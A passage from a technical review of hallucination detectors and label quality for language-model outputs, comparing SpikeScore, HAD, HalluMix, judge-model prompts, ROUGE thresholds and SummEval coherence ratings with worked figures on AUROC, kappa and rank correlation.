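| SAPLMA alone | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| PRISM | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ICR Probe | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SpikeScore | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

PRISM and ICR Probe are also designed to transfer. PRISM uses prompts to make a model's activations more informative, and ICR Probe tracks how the activations change from layer to layer. SpikeScore beat ICR Probe by about 0.04 on two models and by 0.01 or less on the others.

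The follow-up conversation improves detection even without a trained probe. Perplexity, a score based only on token probabilities, had an average AUROC of 0.60 to 0.64 on the original answers. Measuring its spikes over 20 turns raised the average to between 0.67 and 0.72.

The paper also derives a lower bound on the chance that a hallucinated answer scores higher than a sound one. Suppose that the average SpikeScore of hallucinated answers is at least δ times that of sound ones, and that their standard deviation is at most r times as large. Suppose also that the standard deviation for sound answers is at most c times their average. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far below its average, then gives:

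P ≥ (δ − 1)² / ((r² + 1)c² + (δ − 1)²)

The researchers measured values of about δ = 2, r = 2.5 and c = 0.2 on the five test datasets mixed together. These values give a bound of 1 / (7.25 × 0.04 + 1), or 0.775. Because the datasets were mixed, the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for a new task or for any one of the five datasets, and some of the measured AUROCs are below it.

The paper's closest test to summarisation uses passages from RAGTruth. With SAPLMA trained on CoQA, SpikeScore had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.85. However, the models used the retrieved passages to answer questions rather than summarising them. They also wrote new answers, so RAGTruth's human labels could not apply.

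*Beyond In-Domain Detection* tests one method with fixed weights on several kinds of question, but AUROC doesn't show whether one threshold would work for all of them. Summaries may not produce the same spikes, since a prompt to continue might simply lead the model to add more details from the article. Each check also requires 19 extra replies, and stopping early wouldn't save much because accuracy levels off only after 15 to 20 turns.

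Later results in *TriLens* (2026) suggest that the size of the transfer problem depends on the datasets. SAPLMA averaged an AUROC of 0.68 on datasets it hadn't trained on, about 0.1 higher than in the SpikeScore tests. ICR Probe scored 0.74, and the paper's own method, which measures how uncertain the model's prediction is at each layer, scored 0.85. *TriLens* used four benchmarks and didn't test SpikeScore, so its 0.85 can't be compared with SpikeScore's 0.79.

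### One model for eleven types of error

Another approach is to train a detector on many tasks from the start, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did in *HAD*. Xu and colleagues presented the work in the industry track of ACL 2026, a conference on language processing. Their models sort errors into eleven categories:

| What the output conflicts with | Categories |
|---|---|
| The instructions | Wrong type of task; unmet requirement, such as length |
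| The source text | Contradiction; unsupported information; omission |
| Itself | Self-contradiction; structural incoherence |
| The world | Wrongly recalled fact; wrong inference from facts; invented entity; invented claim about a real entity |

This definition of hallucination covers much more than false or unsupported content. "Structural incoherence" includes repetitive and disjointed text, so HAD should arguably flag the jumbled Moon summary, although every claim in it is true and supported. The user can at least see from the category label which kind of fault the model detected.

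Xu and colleagues built the training data from correct outputs in existing datasets, including summaries, dialogue, stories, poems, paraphrases and solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4o inserted an error of a chosen type into each one and marked its location. A second round of GPT-4o checks removed about 18% of the results. The final set had 90,172 examples, about a third of them without errors.

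The researchers fine-tuned models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters to name the category, quote the faulty words and write a correction in a single pass. For the ten-hour Moon summary, the ideal output would be the category "contradiction", the quote "ten hours" and the summary corrected to say "about two and a half hours".

They also built a test set, HADTest, in the same way. It has 2,248 examples, half of them with errors, and two people checked each inserted error. HAD-14B, the largest model, correctly classified 89.1% of examples as with or without an error, compared with 63.1% for GPT-4o. HAD-14B's F1, calculated from matching words, was 76.0 for locating errors and 78.0 for correcting them.

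HAD's accuracy at choosing the exact category is less certain. The main results give 83.1%, but the paper's breakdown by category works out at about 76%. In that breakdown, F1 is 89.7 for structural incoherence and 71.4 for contradictions of the source, but only 35.9 for wrongly recalled facts and 26.9 for wrong inferences. HAD often labelled these last two kinds of error as correct, probably because a 14-billion-parameter model contains too little factual knowledge. Supplying a relevant Wikipedia paragraph raised F1 to 52.2 for wrong inferences, but only to 37.8 for wrongly recalled facts.

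### Planted errors and natural ones

HADTest gives HAD an advantage because GPT-4o inserted the errors in both the training and the test examples. Xu and colleagues therefore also used three outside benchmarks. HaluEval has three main tasks with errors that ChatGPT wrote on request, plus a general set of real chatbot replies. FactCHD covers factual errors in question answering, and FaithBench covers the faithfulness of summaries by recent language models. HAD-14B-Binary is a version of HAD that gives a yes-or-no verdict instead of a category.

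| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | HAD-14B | HAD-14B-Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions (accuracy, %) | 86.3 | 50.7 | 86.7 | 92.4 |
| HaluEval dialogue (accuracy, %) | 73.6 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| HaluEval summaries (accuracy, %) | 71.4 | 72.1 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| HaluEval general replies (accuracy, %) | 81.3 | 81.8 | 79.9 | 76.6 |
| FactCHD (F1) | 51.9 | 63.0 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| FaithBench (balanced accuracy, %) | 56.3 | 52.9 | 51.9 | 57.7 |

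On summaries, HAD-14B-Binary scored 84.6% on HaluEval but 57.7% on FaithBench, where guessing scores 50%. HAD's training on planted errors may explain part of this gap, because HaluEval's errors are also planted and FaithBench's aren't. HAD also did slightly worse than GPT-4o on the general replies, which fits this pattern. But every detector in the comparison did poorly on FaithBench, so its examples are probably also harder.

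These tests keep HAD's weights and decision rule fixed, so they meet the strictest definition of a single method. But they don't show transfer to a new task, because HAD had trained on summaries, dialogue and questions from other datasets. Xu and colleagues name the reliance on synthetic errors as a limitation. Another limitation is that HAD looks for a single faulty passage, while real outputs may contain several.

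### Three tasks in one format

HAD's table uses three different metrics, which makes it hard to compare the tasks. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) instead converts 18 existing datasets into a single format and draws a balanced sample of about 6,500 examples. Each example has a list of source passages, a response and a label for whether the passages support the response. The examples don't include a question, so the same check applies to every task.

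- **Entailment pairs.** The premise becomes the source and the hypothesis becomes the response. "Entailment" counts as faithful, while "neutral" and "contradiction" count as hallucinated.
- **Summaries.** A human-written summary counts as faithful to its own document. To create a hallucinated example, the researchers attached the summary to an unrelated document.
- **Questions.** Correct answers count as faithful, and a language model expanded one-word answers into sentences. The hallucinated examples use wrong answers, such as another number from the same passage.

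The researchers then cut the sources into chunks and shuffled them. They added ten irrelevant chunks to each faithful example, to imitate poor search results. They added none to the hallucinated examples, in case one happened to support the response. As a result, a detector trained on HalluMix could learn to recognise faithful examples by their irrelevant text.

Emery and colleagues, who work for Quotient AI, compared the company's own detector with six others. The last three columns below show their published accuracies, averaged over the datasets of each type.

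| Accuracy | Overall | Entailment pairs | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Lynx 8B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Ragas Faithfulness | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Azure Groundedness | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Vertex AI Grounding | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

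Quotient's detector came first overall without coming first on any of the three tasks, and an operator who chose it for summaries would be using the sixth-best of seven. MiniCheck went from first on entailment pairs to last on summaries, while Lynx went from last to first. (Azure's figures may be too high, because it couldn't process 304 of the longest examples.)

Emery and colleagues link these changes to length. Responses average 11 tokens in the entailment pairs, 32 in the questions and 174 in the summaries. MiniCheck and Quotient's detector check one sentence at a time and reject a response if any sentence fails. They caught nearly all the hallucinated summaries but also rejected many faithful ones. The researchers suggest that a sentence such as "They lifted off on Monday" is hard to verify without the sentence that identifies "they". The rejection rule probably adds to the problem,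 since a longer summary has more chances of a false alarm. Lynx and HHEM read the whole response at once. On government reports, Lynx had an accuracy of 0.94 and MiniCheck 0.51.

But HalluMix also favours whole-text detectors because it creates hallucinated examples by attaching summaries to the wrong documents. Such a summary is entirely unsupported, so a single score for the whole text is enough to catch it. On HaluEval, where a summary might contain one false detail among several true ones, Xu and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 38% for HHEM, compared with 83% on HalluMix's summaries. HalluMix's ranking for summaries is therefore a poor guide to which detector would catch a single error, such as a wrong date.

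The "faithful" labels have a problem too. XSum, one of the summary datasets, uses the introductory sentences of BBC articles as summaries, and Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 77% of those they checked. If that rate holds in HalluMix, a perfect detector of unsupported content would be marked wrong on 77% of the XSum examples labelled "faithful". Because those are half of the XSum examples, its accuracy on XSum would be about 0.62. The seven detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.80.

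HalluMix keeps each detector's weights and thresholds fixed across all tasks, so it tests a single method in the strictest sense. It doesn't report AUROC, so readers can't tell whether a detector that flags too many summaries still ranks them well and only needs a different threshold.

### SHROOM's ambiguous cases

*SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes SHROOM, an earlier test in which 42 teams competed. Its 4,000 labelled outputs were 1,500 definitions of words, 1,500 translations and 1,000 paraphrases. Five people judged whether a reference text supported everything in each output, and the majority decided the label. For definitions, the reference was a correct definition. For translations and paraphrases, it could be either the input or a correct output, since both should mean the same. The organisers left out summarisation because they considered its annotation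 too unreliable.

In the track without access to the models that wrote the outputs, the best system reached 0.847 accuracy. Labelling every output as free of hallucinations would have scored 0.593, and the organisers' baseline, a small language model with a prompt adapted from SelfCheckGPT, scored 0.697. The best score in the track that allowed access to the models was 0.813, so access didn't seem to help.

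The annotators split three to two on about 30% of the outputs. In one case, they seem to have disagreed about whether the word "cigarette" implies tobacco. A system that guessed on these closely split outputs and got all the others right would score 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, almost exactly the winning result. Mickus and colleagues point out that the top scores are consistent with this pattern. This doesn't prove that the systems were guessing, but it suggests that much of the remaining error comes from outputs on which people also disagree.

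SHROOM's ranking is a weak test of whether one method works on many tasks. Teams could tune their systems on 1,000 labelled examples from the same three tasks, and the ranking is based on accuracy pooled across those tasks. Definitions had the most hallucinations and paraphrases the fewest, so a system could gain some accuracy just from recognising the task.

### New questions and new models

A detector can also fail when the task stays the same but the questions or the model change. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in Arabic question answering that tested detectors under these changes. In one test, detectors scored five models' answers to 206 new questions, after training on other answers from the same models. In the other, both the questions and the models were new. The labels record whether each answer is factually correct, and the rules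 barred detectors from searching for evidence.

| Test AUROC | New questions | New questions and new models |
|---|---|---|
| REGLAT | 0.772 | 0.745 |
| ARBERT baseline | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| AyahVerse | 0.763 | 0.730 |
| NAMAA | 0.760 | 0.767 |
| MARBERT baseline | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| Sense | 0.746 | 0.720 |

REGLAT, which won on new questions, averages three Arabic language models fine-tuned as classifiers, while NAMAA, which won on new models, uses only one. Nine of the eleven systems scored lower when the models were also new, but the median change was a loss of only 0.027. The second test had 412 answers, so a change of that size could be chance for any one system, though the overall decline is fairly clear.

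Rathmayr and colleagues found an even smaller effect with their RAGTruth probe. When they had already kept the test documents out of training, also excluding other outputs from the model that wrote the test outputs lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.003.

The two HalluScoring tests measure transfer with fixed weights, but only within question answering. They also show that a detector's threshold can be poor even when its ranking holds up against another detector's. On new models, Sense ranked answers about as well as the ARBERT baseline, with almost the same AUROC, but its threshold was much worse. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound answers, was 48.3, compared with 62.8 for the baseline.

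Teams scored far higher on the development set, which they used to check their systems before the final test. REGLAT's AUROC fell from 0.941 in development to 0.772 on the test's new questions. Alansari and colleagues warn against attributing the drop to the new questions alone, because the development set mixed two datasets while the test used only HalluScore, whose creators had kept questions that often make models hallucinate.

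The published counts suggest a further cause, overlap between the question sets. HalluScore has 827 questions, and the training and test sets appear to use all of them (621 and 206). If so, the 100 HalluScore questions in the development set must also appear in one of those two sets, most likely the training set. REGLAT's AUROC fell much less, from 0.792 to 0.745, in the test with new models, where the development set seems to contain only HalluScore questions.

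*CrossHallu* (2026) used HalluScore to test detectors that read internal states. Training a detector on questions in English and testing it on the same questions in Arabic, or the reverse, lowered its performance with every model. For most models, detectors trained on another Arabic dataset did better on HalluScore than those trained on HalluScore itself, so changing the language harmed these detectors more than changing the questions.

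## Two audits of the labels that benchmarks use

A detector's AUROC depends on labels, which people seldom write for question answering. Benchmarks usually have a short reference answer for each question, and a program labels a model's answer by comparing it with the reference. The program may count shared words, run an entailment model or prompt a judge model. Two recent audits compared such labels with human ones, and both found large, one-sided errors.

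### How ROUGE labels an answer

The first audit, *The Illusion of Progress*, concentrates on ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for grading summaries. The common version, ROUGE-L, is an F1 score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that sequence has L words:

precision = L / number of words in the answer

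recall = L / number of words in the reference

The researchers followed earlier studies and labelled an answer as hallucinated if it scored below 0.3. They give examples of three ways this labelling rule goes wrong. The scores in the table are based on these definitions.

| Question | Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.15 | hallucinated |
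| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | hallucinated |
| How many episodes does season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* have? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | sound |

The first kind of error is the most common. When the reference is a single word, a correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1), so any correct answer of six or more words scores below 0.3.

### Cohen's kappa on 200 answers

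Three people judged each of 200 answers that Mistral 7B had given to real Google queries from the NQ-Open dataset. They marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and the researchers counted refusals as incorrect. The researchers deliberately picked many answers on which ROUGE and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed.

The published precision and recall fit these counts:

| | Hallucinated and flagged | Sound but flagged | Hallucinated but passed | Sound and passed |
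|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 67 | 100 | 3 | 30 |
| Judge model | 67 | 24 | 3 | 106 |

ROUGE matches the human verdict on 97 of the 200 answers, or 48.5%. Some of that is luck, because two labellers who ignored the answers would still agree now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

ROUGE flags 83.5% of the answers and people flag 35%. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would flag 0.835 × 0.35 of the answers and both would pass 0.165 × 0.65, so they would agree on 40% by chance. They actually agree on 48.5%, so ROUGE's kappa is (0.485 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.14. The judge model agrees with people on 173 answers, and its kappa is 0.72.

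So ROUGE catches nearly every hallucination, but 100 of its 167 flags are wrong. (The main text of the paper describes ROUGE the other way round, as precise but prone to miss hallucinations. Its abstract and its table agree with the counts above.)

The 0.14 is probably lower than a random sample would give, because whenever the two labels conflict, one must be wrong. But conflicts are common in the full dataset too. When Mistral got no worked examples in its prompt, ROUGE labelled 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers correct and the judge model 39.0%.

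### The same detectors with different labels

The researchers then computed each detector's AUROC twice, once with ROUGE labels and once with the judge model's. Besides semantic entropy and perplexity, they tested two scores based on internal states. Eigenscore measures how much those states vary between sampled answers, and eRank measures how spread out they are within one answer. These are the results for Mistral on NQ-Open, without worked examples:

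| AUROC | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last place to first. With ROUGE labels, the best method in the table is a word count, as one would expect if ROUGE marks most long answers as hallucinated.

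The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* reports a drop of up to 45.9%, which is perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584 divided by the later score. Dividing by the earlier score, as is usual, gives 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing scores 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

This is also the most extreme case. Semantic entropy's average score across NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD fell from 0.782 to 0.712 with Mistral but rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760, with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding five worked examples to the prompt to show the model how brief its answers should be brought the two sets of labels closer together. Perplexity with Llama then averaged 0.78 with either set of labels.

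No detector in the paper has an AUROC below 0.5, even when its score barely works. The researchers may have picked each score's direction after seeing the results, which would make weak detectors look a little better than they are.

ROUGE does better without the fixed threshold. Its raw scores separated the answers that the judge model labelled correct from the others with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, while BERTScore, SummaC and two other alternatives all scored lower. Much of the trouble with ROUGE labels therefore seems to come from the threshold of 0.3, which is too high for a model that answers in full sentences.

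### Answer length as a detector

Length is still a useful clue when the judge model supplies the labels. The researchers tried three length scores: the length of the answer, the average length of ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. With worked examples in the prompt, the averages over the three datasets were:

| AUROC, judge labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
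| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

For each model, one of the length scores comes within about 0.03 of the best detector. Which one differs between models, so an operator would need labelled answers to know which to use. Without worked examples, semantic entropy leads the best length score by 0.08 with Llama and 0.07 with Mistral. The paper's statement that length can rival or exceed semantic entropy is true of some individual datasets but not of these averages.

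The case against Eigenscore is stronger. Its correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may be little more than a compute-intensive way to measure length. For semantic entropy, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.63.

In a further test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no information. After four repetitions, the measured AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

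### Two formulas for a hallucination

ROUGE penalises long answers because it only counts words, but a judge model can make the same mistake if its prompt contains the wrong definition. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two rules for labelling an answer a, given a set of reference answers R. A label of 1 means hallucinated:

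y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊭ c

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊨ ¬c, or such that c is specific and false

R ⊭ c means the reference R doesn't support the claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c means R contradicts c. A specific claim is one that can be checked, such as a name, a date or a number. Under the first rule, everything that goes beyond the reference is a hallucination, while the second requires an error.

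One of the audit's questions is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". The second answer below is shortened from a real one, and the others are invented for comparison.

| Answer | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | 1 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Tasmania | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only on the second answer, which is correct and adds a true detail. Chatbots write such answers all the time.

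A model that summarises an article is given the article, and its user may well want it to add nothing. Faithfulness is an odder standard for trivia questions, because the model is not shown the reference answer and there is no reason to expect its own answer to add nothing to that one word. Valjakka and colleagues accept faithfulness as a target for summaries and object only to its use, often unstated, in benchmarks meant to measure factual correctness.

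The audit used 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question. One person labelled the 900 answers according to y_fact, looking up any detail that the reference didn't settle. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.81.

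Even careful human labels depend on rules about what counts as a hallucination. The second audit counted "I am not sure" as sound because it makes no false claim, while the first counted refusals as hallucinations.

### Judge models with two prompts

Valjakka and colleagues gave seven judge models two main prompts. The first defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or fails to support, and it forbids outside knowledge. Under the second, a detail missing from the reference is a hallucination only if it is false. The table gives the kappa between four of the judges and the human labels, first for one prompt and then for the other, and includes two methods that use no prompt.

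| Source of the labels | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.28 → 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Entailment model | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

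With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 of Llama's answers and missed one hallucination. With the second, it wrongly flagged 20 and missed 13. It also flagged 144 of Mistral's 147 sound answers when given the first prompt.

Claude Opus 4.7's labels changed much less, because they were already close to factual correctness with the first prompt. That doesn't make Claude the better judge, because the first prompt asks for faithfulness to the reference. Many of GPT-5.4's "errors" are therefore what the instructions called for, and Claude's higher kappa may mean that it followed them less literally. Valjakka and colleagues have no human labels for faithfulness, so they can't say which model applied the first prompt more accurately.

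The second prompt is also longer and includes a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a short and a long version of each definition. Over all 900 answers, kappa was 0.41 with the short faithfulness version and 0.31 with the long one, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for correctness. The change in definition therefore accounts for almost all of the gain.

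A clear definition doesn't help every judge. With the second prompt, all seven models labelled six simple test cases correctly, but Llama-3-8B began to miss most of the hallucinations in real answers, including 117 of the 153 in Mistral's.

The entailment model was the worst source of labels. It took the reference as its premise and the answer as its hypothesis, and the researchers flagged any answer with an entailment probability below 0.5. This wrongly flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers. Lowering the threshold to 0.01, the best value for these answers, raised the kappa only to between 0.22 and 0.40. A one-word reference can't entail a whole sentence of detail, so this result isn't evidence against using entailment models on summaries.

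Once the researchers had tuned its threshold, ROUGE-L erred in the opposite direction, missing more hallucinations than it falsely reported. The best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, whereas Valjakka and colleagues found in a review of earlier work that developers of detectors had used 0.3 or 0.5.

### Removing the elaborations

If true additions cause the false alarms, removing them should stop the alarms. Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol reduce each of the 140 answers that both people had labelled as sound to its core, only by deleting words, without changing or reordering the rest. People who didn't know the judge's labels then checked the shortened answers and rejected two. The average length of the remaining 138 fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

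GPT-5-mini labelled both versions of each answer with the first prompt. All the answers were sound, but it flagged 73 of the full versions (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%) as hallucinated. Shortening changed the label from hallucinated to sound for 45 answers and from sound to hallucinated for four. Elaboration therefore accounted for more than half of the false alarms.

This probably also helps explain why length works so well as a detector in some benchmarks. Longer answers contain more additions, so a detector that measures length will score better when the labels penalise additions.

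The correctness prompt is also less reliable on long answers. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the human labels on 4 to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18 to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The first annotator's labels may also be less reliable on long answers, since the two annotators agreed less on answers that the length limit had cut off. But the judges' agreement with the first annotator fell further than the second annotator's did. A judge model validated on one-line answers may therefore be a poor source of labels for summaries.

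### True additions in summaries

Both audits cover question answering. In summarisation, an operator may want to find every unsupported claim and also know which ones are false. The Moon summary that names Armstrong and the one with the ten-hour walk are both unfaithful, but only the second would mislead a reader, because its unsupported claim is false.

Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested whether judge models can distinguish these cases. They built a benchmark, FHSumBench, from news summaries that annotators had checked in earlier projects. A program found a person, place or organisation in a summary and inserted a short description of it. A correct description makes the summary unfaithful but true, and a random description of something else makes it unfaithful and false. In a summary that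 mentioned Belfast, the correct description was "a city of the United Kingdom" and the false one was "a city in America".

The result was 501 summaries with a true addition, 410 with a false one and 425 with none. The judges had to decide whether each summary was faithful and whether it was factual, and they got credit for a summary only if both verdicts were right.

| Accuracy | No addition | True addition | False addition |
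|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.94 |

The models detected false additions easily but struggled with true ones. The larger Qwen model did worse on true additions than the smaller one, and step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o worse on them too. Qi and colleagues read 30 of GPT-4o's errors from the step-by-step test. In 19 of them, it had rated the summary faithful because it used outside knowledge or treated the added words as part of the article. In one case, its output described the phrase "home nation of the United Kingdom" as true of Scotland but irrelevant, yet still rated the summary faithful. Having the model retrieve evidence for each claim corrected about half of these 19 errors.

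With GPT-5.4 on trivia questions, a judge with a faithfulness prompt flagged true additions that the benchmark should have accepted. The judges here made the opposite error and missed many true additions that they were supposed to flag. If a benchmark used such a judge to label summaries for faithfulness, its labels would contain errors in the cases where faithfulness and factual correctness differ.

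The figures have several limitations. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may do better. The additions are all short descriptions attached to a name, but models also add material in other ways. The scoring counts it as an error when a judge calls a true addition unfaithful and false, though an operator who cares only about faithfulness would be content with that answer. Some of the summaries without insertions may also not be fully faithful. To prepare one group of them, the researchers removed only the passages that annotators had marked as false, so true but unsupported details could remain. The score of 0.51 may therefore understate GPT-4o's accuracy on this category.

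The paper's overall scores are lower than the table suggests. The paper reports a recall of 0.465 for GPT-4o, although the model's three accuracies average 0.62. The lower figure is the sum of those accuracies divided by four, so the calculation seems to include a fourth category, faithful but false, that has no examples. The paper averages its random baseline over only three categories, which makes the judges look closer to guessing than they are.

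### Metrics that work on one dataset and fail on another

A label source validated on one dataset may still fail on another. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied several automatic metrics to four datasets of dialogue and question answering. The metrics could be compared with existing labels on two of these: HaluEval and Begin, which has three sets of dialogues.

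Four of the metrics were a GPT-4 judge, a dialogue-trained classifier called Critic, the question-based method Q², and BERTScore similarity to the source text. Q² generates questions about the output and checks whether the source gives the same answers. The first two metrics give yes-or-no verdicts, so the table shows their F1, weighted by class size. For the other two, it shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which is not comparable with F1.

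| | GPT-4 (F1) | Critic (F1) | Q² (AUC-PR) | BERTScore (AUC-PR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Begin, TC | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Begin, WoW | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| HaluEval questions | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Only GPT-4 was clearly better than guessing on all five sets. Critic did well on Begin but no better than chance on HaluEval's dialogues, although it had been trained on dialogue. BERTScore's 0.70 and 0.67 on the first two sets mean little, because most outputs there are hallucinated and BERTScore, at its best threshold, flagged every output.

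Kulkarni and colleagues describe all of these as human labels, but HaluEval's labels for these two tasks come from the instructions given to ChatGPT. Only Begin therefore provides evidence about human judgement.

On the other two datasets, TruthfulQA and FaithDial, the researchers scored new outputs from 37 models of 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Whether larger models seemed to hallucinate less depended on the metric, and only the GPT-4 judge showed a significant effect of size on both datasets with every test. Some Gemma models often declined to answer, which got low scores from BERTScore but high ones from Critic and GPT-4.

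## Coherence scoring with UniEval and G-Eval

Coherence has no reference answer to compare a text with, so researchers test coherence scores against human ratings. Most use SummEval, in which people rated each summary separately for coherence and faithfulness. Researchers can therefore check whether a score that works for one also works for the other.

### How people rated summaries in SummEval

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had written for 100 CNN/DailyMail news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written about summarisation rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, faithfulness (SummEval's term is "consistency"), fluency and relevance. Fluency is how well formed each sentence is, and relevance is whether the summary includes only the important information.

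The experts' average ratings show that coherence and faithfulness come apart in real summaries.

| Source of the summaries | Coherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| NEUSUM, which copies whole sentences from the article | 3.22 | 4.98 |
| GPT-2, with no training on summaries | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| BART, trained on summaries | 4.18 | 4.94 |
| CNN/DailyMail's own summaries | 3.26 | 4.47 |

Sentences copied from the source are nearly always faithful to it, but they don't always follow from one another. The dataset's own summaries scored poorly on coherence because many of them are bullet points joined into a paragraph.

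A summary can also score poorly on both coherence and faithfulness. One summary is about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. It opens with the tourist who filmed the incident and continues "he lost his footing", so a reader would think the tourist fell. The experts gave it an average of 2.7 for coherence and 2.0 for faithfulness.

Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The crowd workers reached 0.49 and the experts 0.41. The experts then reviewed the ratings where they differed by more than two points, and their alpha rose to 0.71. They could see each other's ratings during this review, so the higher figure partly reflects discussion rather than independent judgement. Coherence and relevance remained the most disputed qualities. The crowd's average ratings had almost no correlation with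 the experts', and later studies generally treat the experts' ratings as the standard.

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculated agreement on each quality by comparing each expert with the median of the other two. The average alpha was 0.75 for faithfulness, 0.60 for coherence and 0.42 for relevance.

### Rank correlation

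A rank correlation measures whether two sets of scores put the same items in the same order. Suppose that experts and an automatic metric score four summaries for coherence:

| Summary | Experts' rating | Experts' rank | Metric's score | Metric's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0.7 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |

Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between the two ranks of each item. With n items and no ties:

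ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.80

Kendall's τ compares pairs of items. Of the six pairs here, five are in the same order in both lists and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Both measures run from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order), and 0 means no relationship. Like AUROC, they depend only on the order of the scores.

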